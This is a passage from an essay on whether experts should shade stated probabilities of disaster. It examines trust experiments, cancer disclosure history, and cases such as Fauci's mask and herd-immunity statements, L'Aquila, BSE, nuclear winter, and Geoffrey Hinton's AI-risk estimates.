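The distinction between good and bad news may still be right, and it can be reconciled with Petersen's experiments, though they seem at first to contradict it. Hyde's examples are unflattering facts about scientists, whereas Petersen's participants heard unflattering facts about a vaccine. An official who volunteers that a product has a fault gives people a reason to think her honest. A scientist who volunteers that a drug company pays him does too, but he also gives them a reason to doubt him. A 10% chance of a pandemic is bad news about viruses and doesn't discredit the epidemiologist who reports it, so Hyde's argument gives her no reason to misstate it.

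If disclosing industry funding makes people trust a scientist less, she might have a reason to hide it. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, a popular article by Hyde, discusses this possibility. Some people mistakenly think that good scientists never have conflicts of interest, so one could defend lying about conflicts to protect trust that the scientists deserve. Hyde calls this a "noble lie" and adds that most people think it is wrong. Kerr and colleagues distinguish trust, which the audience gives, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the speaker. Ideally the two match, but a lie that raises trust in all industry-funded scientists would also raise it in those who are biased and therefore less trustworthy.

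### After the first figure turns out wrong

An expert who hides her uncertainty may look better at first but worse later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested for both effects in a single trial, reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. In one version, the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and promised that it would end restrictions. In the other, the official said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data allowed nothing more exact, and only hoped that restrictions would end. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

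Before the correction, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine, so the official gained nothing from false confidence. After the correction, trust fell in both groups, but more among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34). The true figure was also outside the cautious official's range, so admitting doubt seems to have limited his loss of trust.

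The study was small and used an imaginary announcement, and its participants began with little faith in the government's handling of the pandemic. The confident official also differed from the cautious one in several ways, so some of the lost trust may have come from the broken promise about restrictions rather than the missing range.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 2,165 people in December 2020. Everyone saw the same central estimate for a vaccine, but some people also saw a range, and some of those saw an explanation of the range. At first, the range did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated. The only clear drawback was that people who read the explanation about side effects rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Later in the survey, new data from the manufacturer put the vaccine at the bad end of the range. After the bad news about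 effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the central estimate.

The results for safety were weaker. The estimated risk of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of those who had seen only the original figure said that the new one was about what they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suspect that both numbers seemed tiny. If so, a liar may gain almost nothing by tripling a very small probability. The epidemiologist's 10% is large enough that people would probably notice if it were tripled, but an expert who raises a risk from 0.1% to 0.3% could be lying without any effect.

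Forecasters who raise an alarm face the opposite problem, since the disaster may not come. Batteux and colleagues summarise three studies, with mixed results, of forecasts that events seemed to contradict. People who learned of a terrorist attack and then looked at the forecasts thought forecasters who had expressed uncertainty were more credible and less to blame. Investors had less trust in advisers who had predicted returns wrongly and without admitting doubt, but didn't withdraw their money. In a study of geological forecasts, forecasters who had expressed uncertainty lost about as much credibility after an unlikely event as those who had sounded certain.

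These results are a reason not to say "a pandemic is coming". They apply much less to an expert who makes up a 30% probability, because five years without a pandemic wouldn't contradict her. Expressing doubt protects her just as it protects honest forecasters.

### Fear of frightening people

Officials who understate a risk often say that they want to avoid panic. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare, and that people who hear a warning are more likely to doubt it or wait to see what their neighbours do than to panic. In survey experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty had no significant effect on people's mood, and Kerr and colleagues found that their balanced texts made people no angrier overall than the persuasive ones. These results make it harder to assume that candour upsets people, but they can't rule out panic in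 a real emergency, because reading a paragraph about unemployment is different from receiving an evacuation order.

Campaigns that frighten people about smoking or unsafe driving tend to have a modest effect on behaviour, and a larger one when they also tell people what to do. This gives some support for exaggerating a risk, because frightened people do sometimes act. But experts can give the same advice while stating the true probability.

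### The doctors who would not say "cancer"

Doctors have had centuries to test the fear that candour does harm, longer than any experiment could run. *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, reports that in 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth but decided that it might seriously endanger medical practice and would not catch on.

In Donald Oken's 1961 survey, which Moore cites, 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, in *Communication*, add that these doctors all worked at one hospital, Michael Reese in Chicago, and that even those who did tell patients often avoided the word "cancer". The doctors said experience had taught them to keep quiet, but their other answers suggested that they had mostly started from personal and emotional convictions. In an earlier survey of 444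 Philadelphia doctors, one described a patient who seemed well until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life and quickly declined.

Most patients, however, said they wanted the truth. In a 1950 study, 89% of 100 people with cancer and 82% of 100 people without it wanted to know. Time magazine reported that Otis Bowen, a family doctor in a small Indiana town, asked 477 of his patients and found that 96.5% would want to be told. These answers don't prove that patients could bear the truth, and most of Bowen's patients were answering about an illness they didn't have.

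By the late 1970s, doctors' attitudes had reversed. Novack and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital, and *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979) reports that 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. Doctors who favoured candour may have been more likely to reply. But even if every doctor who didn't reply would have hidden the diagnosis, about 37% of the whole group would have favoured telling, nearly four times the share in Oken's survey.

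These doctors, like Oken's, gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy, so experience had apparently led two generations to opposite conclusions about whether to tell patients. Part of the explanation may be that as cancer treatment improved, a diagnosis left more room for hope, and patients had to know about it to agree to the treatment. The doctors of 1961 could therefore have been right about some of their patients, though, as Moore observed, their silence kept them from finding out.

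As they predicted, suicide does become more common just after a cancer diagnosis, though it remains rare. But the harm was not widespread enough to justify keeping the truth from nine patients in ten. In *Information needs of cancer patients in west Scotland*, almost all of 250 people who actually had cancer wanted to know their diagnosis, and most wanted to know their chance of a cure.

Some of the old fears about telling patients the truth may have come from how doctors broke the news. Time also reported that Charles Lund, a Boston cancer specialist, guessed that if a doctor abruptly told ten patients "This is cancer," eight might agree to surgery but half of those might never forgive him. Lund objected to brutality, but he thought avoiding the truth could be just as bad.

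### From hiding the diagnosis to shading the odds

Once doctors began telling patients they had cancer, the debate turned to whether to tell them how long they were likely to live. The health-law scholar George Annas cites a 1982 national survey in which 96% of Americans wanted to know if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they would live if their kind of cancer usually killed within a year. When the survey asked doctors about a patient with advanced lung cancer, only 13% said they would give a straight statistical prognosis. Another 28% said they would tell the patient that they couldn't say how long he or she would live, but that most people live no longer than a year.

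Miklos Arato's doctors did not give him the survival statistics for his pancreatic cancer, because he hadn't asked and they thought the figures might destroy his hope. His family sued after he died, and the doctors eventually won in the California Supreme Court.

Yet what patients believe about their odds matters to the treatment they choose. CancerNetwork's *Oncologists need tell terminal patients truth* describes a study, led by Jane Weeks of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, in which patients who thought they would live at least six months were more likely to choose aggressive treatment over care aimed at relieving their symptoms. Those who had overestimated their survival did not live longer, but they were more likely to be readmitted to hospital, undergo attempted resuscitation, or die on a ventilator.

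Weeks didn't randomly assign patients' beliefs, so the optimists may have differed from the realists in other ways. Their doctors weren't necessarily to blame for the optimism either. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* gives two possible explanations for such optimism, that patients misunderstand or deny what they hear, or that doctors think one thing and say another. Whatever the cause, these patients made an important decision using a probability that was too hopeful, and they seem to have died less gently as a result. A doctor who overstates a patient's chances to preserve hope has to consider that likely effect.

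### An experiment with a lie in it

None of these researchers gave people a false probability of a catastrophe, let them act on it and then revealed that the expert had known it was false. Batteux and colleagues came closest, but their participants learned only that the official had been wrong. People forgive mistakes more readily than lies, so the loss of trust after people discover a lie could be much larger than a *d* of 0.34. It could also be smaller, if people decide that the expert meant well.

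A direct test would need at least three groups. One would hear the expert's honest estimate of 10%, another would hear 10% with an explanation of why that justifies a stockpile, and the third would hear 30%. Everyone would then divide a budget between the stockpile and other uses, because asking about trust wouldn't show whether people spend too little or too much. Some of the people who heard 30% would then learn that the expert believed 10%. A few months later, everyone would hear a different expert give an honest warning about a different danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group they compared, and more at the start because some would drop out before the second warning.

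Even this experiment would measure only opinions in a survey, whereas a policy needs a minister, a budget and a majority. A slight average shift in public opinion could decide a close vote or have no effect. Unlike people in an online panel, the committee members the epidemiologist actually addresses can also ask her how she got the number.

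## Cases in which officials and scientists shaded the truth

In a few real emergencies, officials and scientists left enough evidence for us to compare what they told the public with what they believed. The questions in each case are what the speaker believed and how we know, what the public heard, what difference it made, and whether anyone found out. The speaker's belief is usually the hardest to establish, because a false statement may be a lie, an honest mistake, or a view the speaker later gave up for good reasons. Critics often accuse someone of lying when they can prove only that the person was wrong.

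### Fauci on masks

Anthony Fauci directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and advised the White House on COVID-19. On 8 March 2020 he said on *60 Minutes*, "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." According to CBS News' *March 2020* (2020), he said masks may block some droplets but protect people less than they think, and that people who wear them tend to touch their faces more.

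On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth masks in public. In June Fauci told the website TheStreet that "masks work" and that officials had not recommended them earlier because health workers were short of them, as The Hill's *Fauci* reports. Many people took this as a confession. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* presented his explanation alongside a 29 February tweet in which the Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public.

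If Fauci thought in March that masks would protect people, and denied it to save supplies for hospitals, he told a noble lie. The best evidence of what he believed is a private email. On 5 February Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, asked him whether she should take a mask to the airport. PolitiFact quotes his reply that masks were really for infected people, and that a typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus". Reason's *Anthony Fauci May Not Have 'Lied' About Face Masks* adds his next remark, that it might give "some slight benefit" against large droplets. One traveller's mask would not have caused a shortage, so he had no obvious reason to mislead her. He told the country much the same a month later.

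Fauci didn't hide the shortage in March either. *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020) gives a longer version of the interview. When the interviewer asked whether widespread mask use could lead to a shortage, he answered, "Exactly, that's the point."

In January 2024 Fauci gave congressional investigators three reasons for his early advice on masks (House Oversight Committee, *Fauci Part 2 Transcript*, 2024). Officials expected a shortage, had no good evidence that masks worked outside hospitals, and didn't realise that 50 to 60% of the people spreading the virus had no symptoms. He said he changed his position when all three assumptions proved wrong, and denied that this was flip-flopping.

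Two details in the transcript count against Fauci. He had told Burwell that the virus was small enough to pass through mask material. When a questioner pointed out that neither the virus nor the material had changed since then, he replied that he had been referring to masks that gape at the sides. He also admitted that there had been early hints that people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

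On balance, the evidence suggests that Fauci changed his mind and did not lie, though saying there was "no reason" to wear a mask was too strong, since he thought masks had a slight benefit. Reason magazine's verdict that he may not have lied but was not exactly honest seems fair. He advised against masks both because he thought they gave little protection and because they were in short supply. He emphasized protection in March but explained the advice by the shortage in June, which made his earlier reason look like a pretext.

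Nobody can say how many people went without masks because of Fauci's advice, since the CDC, the Surgeon General and the World Health Organization (WHO) were giving similar advice. The damage to his reputation is easier to see. In May 2020 Facebook pages were sharing the March clip without its date, as if he still opposed masks. The dispute has lasted six years. HealthDay's *Scientists Defend Fauci's Pandemic Work As Senate Hearing Turns Bitter* (2026) describes a July 2026 hearing at which Republican senators used more than 1,100 pages of his diary to reopen arguments about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 100 times, which is not an admission of guilt. The main accusation at the hearing concerned virus research in China, and he denies it.

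### A threshold that rose with the polls

Fauci's estimates of the herd-immunity threshold are much closer to a misstated probability. The threshold is the share of people who must be immune before each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. It equals 1 − 1/*R*₀, where *R*₀ is the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If *R*₀ is 3, two of every three people must be immune, so the threshold is about 67%.

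The New York Times article *How much herd immunity is enough* (2020) traced how Fauci's figure rose, and he discussed it again on CNN three days later.

| Date in 2020 | Fauci's figure |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% |
| About late November, in television interviews | 70–75% |
| Mid-December, to CNBC | 75–85% |
| The next day, to the New York Times (published 24 December) | 70–90%, and perhaps close to 90% |
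| 27 December, on CNN | 70–85% |

Anthony Fauci told the New York Times that he had raised his public estimates of the herd immunity threshold for Covid-19 partly because of new science and partly because he sensed that the country was ready to hear a higher number. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he said 70 to 75%. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80 or 85%. He believed the real range was 70 to 90% but would not say 90% in public, because it might discourage people.

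The differences between these figures are larger than they look. A threshold of 75% fits a virus that each infected person would pass to four others, while 90% fits one that each would pass to ten. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% also cuts the share of Americans who could go without immunity from a quarter to a tenth. People also used the number to guess when normal life would return. In a December talk covered by the Harvard Gazette (2020), Fauci said that vaccinating 75 to 80% of the population might bring something close to normality by the end of 2021. If the threshold was near 90%, that many vaccinations alone would not have reached it.

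On CNN's *State of the Union* (2020), Dana Bash asked Fauci why he hadn't been straight with people from the start. Fauci said it wasn't a matter of being straight, because the figures were "pure estimates". He said he had started from measles, which breaks out again when vaccination falls below 90%, and had gone a little lower because COVID-19 is less contagious. Bash asked again whether polling had influenced him, and he said, "it's a bit of that." He then confirmed to her that the goal was 75 to 80%, not 90%.

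PLOS published a defence of Fauci which argues that he was neither correcting an error nor being evasive, because more contagious variants had appeared and the herd immunity threshold rises with contagiousness. Other epidemiologists told the New York Times that the early range was almost certainly too low, and that the true figure could be 85% or more. These points explain why an honest estimate would have risen during 2020, but they don't explain why Fauci consulted opinion polls before raising his.

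By his own account, Fauci let the public's likely reaction influence the number he gave. We don't know how far that number was from what he believed on any particular date, and he may have come to take 90% seriously only in December. Every figure he gave after the first was within the range he described to the New York Times, so he is more like the panel that says "10%" when it means "5% to 20%" than the epidemiologist who says 30%. But he picked the low end because of its effect, and his listeners would have taken it as his best estimate. If he already believed the wider range in November, that was a misstatement.

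The low figure probably did no good. Support for vaccination rose before Fauci raised the number, so the higher number can't have caused the rise. Perhaps hearing 90% in November would have made the goal seem hopeless. But someone reluctant to take a vaccine might have heard 70% and decided to be one of the 30% who weren't needed. Fauci knew from polls how many people wanted a vaccine, but he had to guess how they would respond to a number.

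Fauci himself told a reporter what he had done. The day the article appeared, The Washington Times (2020) reported that he had admitted intentionally moving the goalposts based on what he thought Americans were ready to hear. Officials later stopped using a herd immunity threshold. The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity* quotes his explanation that people had come to think infections would not fall until the country reached "this mystical level".

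He could honestly have said that the threshold was unknown, as some of his colleagues were already doing. The CDC's website said that experts did not know it, and Katherine O'Brien, the WHO's director of immunisation, told the New York Times, "We should say we just don't know." He could also have given the public the range he gave the reporter. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding a range to a figure reduced trust very little.

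### A meeting to calm L'Aquila

In early 2009 a long series of small and medium-sized earthquakes frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 30 March investigators tapped a phone call from Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, to a regional official. Blitz Quotidiano's *Plachiamo gli imbecilli la telefonata di Bertolaso prima del terremoto all'Aquila* reports that he said he had told his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to hold a meeting in the city the next day to shut up any "imbecille" at once and calm people's worries. Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial* adds that he called the meeting a "media operation".

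The experts met on 31 March to assess the risk of a major earthquake. De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that the scientific community saw "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". This assumes that small shocks release strain that might otherwise cause a large one, and most seismologists think that is wrong. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

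Reports disagree about when De Bernardinis said that there was no danger. Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial* places the statement after the meeting. An account from the journal *Nature*, quoted in Physics Today's *News organizations widely report scientists' dismay over Italian trial result*, says that the interviewer recorded it shortly before the meeting. If *Nature* is right, he can't have been reporting what the experts concluded that day.

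At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April a magnitude-6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people. Residents customarily left their houses after a strong shock, but some had stopped doing so. Hall (2011), in *At Fault?*, describes how a man named Vittorini remembered hearing that each shock made a big one less likely and persuaded his family to stay in their apartment. All three were in bed together when the earthquake came.

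The trial court found that the incomplete and ambiguous information was the main, if not the only, reason the victims stayed at home that night, according to *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*. But the court had to explain particular deaths, so its finding doesn't measure how the whole city responded. A civil court later treated De Bernardinis's words as capable of influencing residents in general, but it still had to decide whether they had influenced the people in its case, as L'Unione Sarda reports in *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*.

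In October 2012 the trial court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* says the verdict concerned how they had assessed and communicated the risk. Many scientists abroad thought the court was punishing the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, and Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the trial one of the most misunderstood events in the recent history of disaster research. In late 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists but not De Bernardinis. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015, and another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

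None of this proves that anyone stated a probability he did not believe. The telephone call shows that Bertolaso had chosen the message before the experts met, but he may have thought it was true. De Bernardinis may have sincerely repeated bad science. *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, published by Science in the net, reports that by the end of the trial even the prosecutor was calling him a "victim" of the seismologists' superficial analysis. The article says this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the meeting was a media operation, because the conclusion of such a meeting would not have depended on the seismologists.

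Saying "no danger" was a mistake even if the danger was small. Suppose the small shocks had raised the chance of a disaster that week to one in a thousand. That would not justify evacuating the city, but it might well justify sleeping in the car for a few nights, which is a minor inconvenience for a family. A resident who is told "no danger" instead of "one in a thousand" has no reason to consider that precaution.

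### "Remote" and "no conceivable risk"

British officials made a similar mistake over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, examined what they had believed in an official inquiry that lasted more than two years, and reported in October 2000.

He found concealment only at the start. In the first half of 1987, just after scientists identified the disease, officials kept the news from the public. The inquiry said this "should not have occurred", according to The Independent. For years afterwards ministers and their advisers sincerely thought the danger to people was remote, partly because of an honest error. The government scientist John Wilesmith quickly traced the disease to cattle feed containing meat and bonemeal, but he attributed the infection to scrapie, a disease of sheep. His explanation, which the inquiry judged reasonable but wrong,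 gave people unwarranted comfort.

Ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe, without always adding that its safety depended on measures to keep possibly infected material out of food. The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, went further and said there was "no conceivable risk from beef". He later told the BBC that this had been a mistake, but said the scientific advice behind it had been given in good faith (BBC News, *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, 2000). The inquiry also criticised two successive chief medical officers for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk (*The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, 2003).

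In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, in whom it causes a fatal brain disease called variant CJD. Hansard (2000), the record of debates in Parliament, quotes Phillips's conclusions that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction and that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. Phillips also concluded that the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

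Phillips also concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* and the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* both report that the government misled people without lying, and both mention the inquiry's word for the government's approach, "sedation". A minister who thinks the danger is remote can mislead without lying if he believes beef is safe but overstates his confidence when he says so. "No conceivable risk" is harder to excuse, because the government had introduced precautions against a risk, so somebody must have thought of it.

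The reassurance also made beef less safe. Brown (2000), in *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*, told Parliament that officials had failed to explain the possible risk to humans even to the people who carried out and enforced the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule protects only cattle has less reason to remove all the spinal cord. The government's claim that beef was safe depended on these workers taking seriously a danger that it was telling the public to disregard.

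Officials' beliefs became known only after the illness had identifiable victims and an inquiry had access to the files. The Independent reports that the first person to die of variant CJD was Stephen Churchill, who died in May 1995 at the age of 19.

### Schneider on being effective and being honest

People who think scientists exaggerate often quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, he said that scientists must tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and caveats, but that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a climate disaster. That requires public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right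 balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant being both.

Critics usually leave out that last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further. Writing in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, he attributed to Schneider a statement Schneider had never made: "Scientists should consider stretching the truth." Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue was in print. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* also calls the quotation a gross misquotation, and reports Schneider's claim that he meant the remark about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

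In his reply in *APS News*, Schneider said he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for caveats or the full range of threats. He proposed that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publish longer articles and books where interested readers can find the caveats. He also wanted any scientist who offers a probability to say how objective or subjective it is and what it is based on.

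His explanation is believable, but his original words were easy to misuse. Talking about a balance between effectiveness and honesty implies that a scientist might give up some of one to get more of the other. He closes by hoping for both, but doesn't say what she should do when she can't have both. His advice about longer publications helps only the few people who read them. A viewer who hears a dramatic statement on television will usually hear nothing else from that scientist on the subject.

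But the remark is not a case of misstatement, because nothing in the interview shows that Schneider gave the public a figure he disbelieved. It does show how much damage a scientist can do by merely appearing to permit misstatement. People were still using one incomplete quotation against him years later, much as a journalist could use an epidemiologist's essay in favour of inflating risks.

### Nuclear winter

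A dispute from the same decade concerned an actual forecast of catastrophe. In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack published a paper in *Science* on the climatic effects of nuclear war. They calculated that after a 5,000-megaton war, smoke from burning cities and forests, together with dust, could block enough sunlight to lower temperatures far inland to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could have severe effects if used on cities.

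Sagan had already described these results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before the *Science* paper appeared. In *Foreign Affairs* he suggested that the threshold for a climatic catastrophe might be around 500 to 2,000 warheads, and argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it. Critics such as the physicist Russell Seitz accused the group of presenting a string of guesses as science for political ends. The criticism had some basis, since the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds to spread the smoke or oceans to keep the land warm.

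In 1986 Schneider and Starley Thompson reported results from a model that included winds and some of the oceans' warmth. They found a much milder cooling, nicknamed "nuclear autumn", and judged the most apocalyptic outcomes extremely unlikely. They still thought that damage to harvests could threaten countries far from the fighting. Critics later portrayed Schneider as an advocate of scary scenarios, but in this case he had publicly weakened the case for one.

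In 1991, Sagan also warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to harm farming in Asia. The smoke stayed too low, and he later listed the prediction among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

More recent models have partly restored the original forecast. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov found that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the earth by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years. But the result depends on how much smoke the fires produce and how high it rises. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter.

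It is therefore not clear that Sagan exaggerated the danger, let alone that he did so knowingly. He wanted disarmament and promoted it in a popular magazine, but this shows only a motive, not what he believed. To prove that he misstated his beliefs, his critics would need a private letter in which he rated the danger lower than he did in public, or an admission like the one Fauci made to the New York Times. His error about Kuwait suggests that he believed his warnings, since he risked his reputation on a forecast that anyone could check within months.

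The effect of the warnings is also uncertain. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek arms control, but he had many other reasons to want it, including the cost of the arms race.

### Scientists who understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate dangers, though the disputes over Schneider and Sagan may suggest that scientists who want action tend to exaggerate them. They call this tendency to understate "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples include predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that scientists err this way partly because their profession values restraint, scepticism and moderation.

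Brysse and colleagues chose which cases to explore, so we can't infer from them how common the tendency is across science. The paper is also consistent with two explanations. A cautious scientist may believe the lower figure, so that her estimate is biased but sincere. Or she may believe the higher figure and publish the lower one because it sounds more respectable, which would be a misstatement even though her colleagues would probably praise her for prudence.

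If scientists commonly understate risks out of caution, an audience that discounts their warnings makes the error worse. An expert might believe the probability of catastrophe is 10% but report 7%. If the government then multiplies her figure by 0.3, it ends up with an estimate of about 2%. She could honestly add 3 points to correct for her own caution, since that would bring her figure back to what she believes, but it would be dishonest to triple it to correct for the government's discount.

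### The lies nobody found

The known cases are a poor guide to how often noble lies work, because a successful one usually stays secret. Suppose officials falsely reassure the public about 100 different dangers, each with a 5% chance of becoming a disaster, and five do. Inquiries into the disasters expose four of the lies, and journalists expose one of the other 95. Historians would know of five lies, four of which preceded a disaster, although only five of all 100 did.

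For the same reason, the epidemiologist can't use these cases to estimate her own chance of exposure. She would need to know how many experts have told such lies, but she can count only those whose lies were discovered. In the example, a lie has an 80% chance of exposure after a disaster but only about a 1% chance otherwise. Someone who had read only about L'Aquila and BSE would greatly overestimate an average liar's chance of exposure. But a defender of noble lies can't assume that the undiscovered ones did good, because some may have caused harm that nobody traced to them.

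The record probably also misses more exaggerations than false reassurances. If hundreds of people die after an official says there is no danger, the survivors want to know what he knew. But if a scientist warns of a 30% chance of disaster and none occurs, most people are relieved, and some will credit her warning with preventing it. So the lack of a proven exaggeration among these cases is weak evidence that scientists seldom exaggerate.

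The cases show more reliably how beliefs come to light. Journalists obtained Fauci's email to Burwell about masks under a freedom of information law, a tapped telephone revealed Bertolaso's plan, and an inquiry revealed the British government's views. Fauci himself explained his herd-immunity figures to a reporter. The event itself did not reveal what anyone had believed in any of these cases. Private records can also clear a speaker, as the email to Burwell largely does for Fauci on masks.

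## What experts say about the probability of AI catastrophe

Fauci told a reporter how he had chosen his herd-immunity figures, and Geoffrey Hinton has been similarly frank about his estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Hinton helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about their dangers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. In June 2024 he answered questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. About 38 minutes into the recording, he says he actually thinks the existential risk is "more than 50%" but adds, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He then gives 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

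McAleese (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI*, attributes another remark to the same session. Hinton calls himself "slightly depressive" and says "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". He moderates his figure to 10 to 20% because other people think there is some clue.

### What Hinton's words support

On the more charitable reading, the higher figure is Hinton's independent impression, based on his own reasoning, and 10 to 20% is his all-things-considered credence, which allows for the views of people who disagree with him. If so, he is saying what he believes when he gives the lower figure. This reading fits his remarks about taking opinions into account and moderating his number. He also has a reason to distrust the higher figure if he knows that he tends towards pessimism. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, called him "kind of a pessimistic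 person" in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2023).

The arithmetic is also possible. If Hinton's own reasoning gives 50% and he takes his colleagues to be at 5%, he reaches 15% by giving his own view about 22% of the weight, which is modest for someone who did so much to create the field. But he can't have averaged the best-known opinions. McAleese describes him as placing himself between Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer who thinks the risk is close to zero, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Those two views average about 50%, so Hinton must have counted many others closer to LeCun, or trusted the optimists more.

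The less charitable reading is that he tells the public a figure he doesn't believe. He says "I actually think" of the higher figure, adds "I don't say that", and calls the lower figure plausible without saying that he believes it. If he still thinks the risk is above 50% after hearing his colleagues' arguments, then 10 to 20% is closer to their credence than to his, and he misstates his own by offering theirs. He sounded gloomier than 10 to 20% when he spoke to a University of Chicago class in January 2024. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes him as cheerful and apparently certain that things would go terribly wrong. He told the students that he had timed his life perfectly and was "going to die before the end", but he was 76 and joking, and they laughed.

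Hinton sometimes weighs the effect of stating a belief. In June 2026 he told a podcast host that today's AI systems are conscious, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He has reportedly said that he seldom emphasises this view because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". A noble liar would give the same kind of reason, but keeping quiet about consciousness deceives nobody unless people take his silence for disbelief.

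He gave METR a different reason for keeping quiet about the higher figure, which was that other people disagreed. He didn't mention panic, ridicule or what the public would do. This makes the kinder reading more likely, as does his volunteering the gap between his two figures on camera. He may also never have decided which figure he believes. People who defer to their colleagues often still find their own argument somewhat persuasive, and they can say "I think" about either view.

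He could have removed the doubt in any interview by saying, "My own reasoning puts it above 50%, but many people I respect think it's lower, so I'd bet on 10 to 20%." He came close to saying this at METR.

### The same figure for different events

Most of his later audiences heard only the lower figure. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 "10% to 20%" (ZME Science). The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gave this as the chance of extinction within three decades and presented it as a change in his estimate, though he had given METR the same range six months earlier. In an interview CBS broadcast in April 2025, he gave 10 to 20% as the chance that AI would take control away from humans (TechSpot). At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August, he gave it as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity (Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton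 warns AI could destroy humanity*).

In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% in the next 20 years. Hinton answered "More or less, yes", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and confirmed that he meant a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, not a certainty that it kills a fifth of people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he was still giving 10 to 20% in September 2026.

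These figures can't all be careful estimates. If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance of catastrophe in 20 years means a 28% chance in 30. An AI takeover must be at least as likely as a takeover that kills everyone, and is probably much more likely. A precise forecaster would therefore have given different figures for these questions. Hinton seems to use "10 to 20%" to mean that the danger is serious and nobody can measure it.

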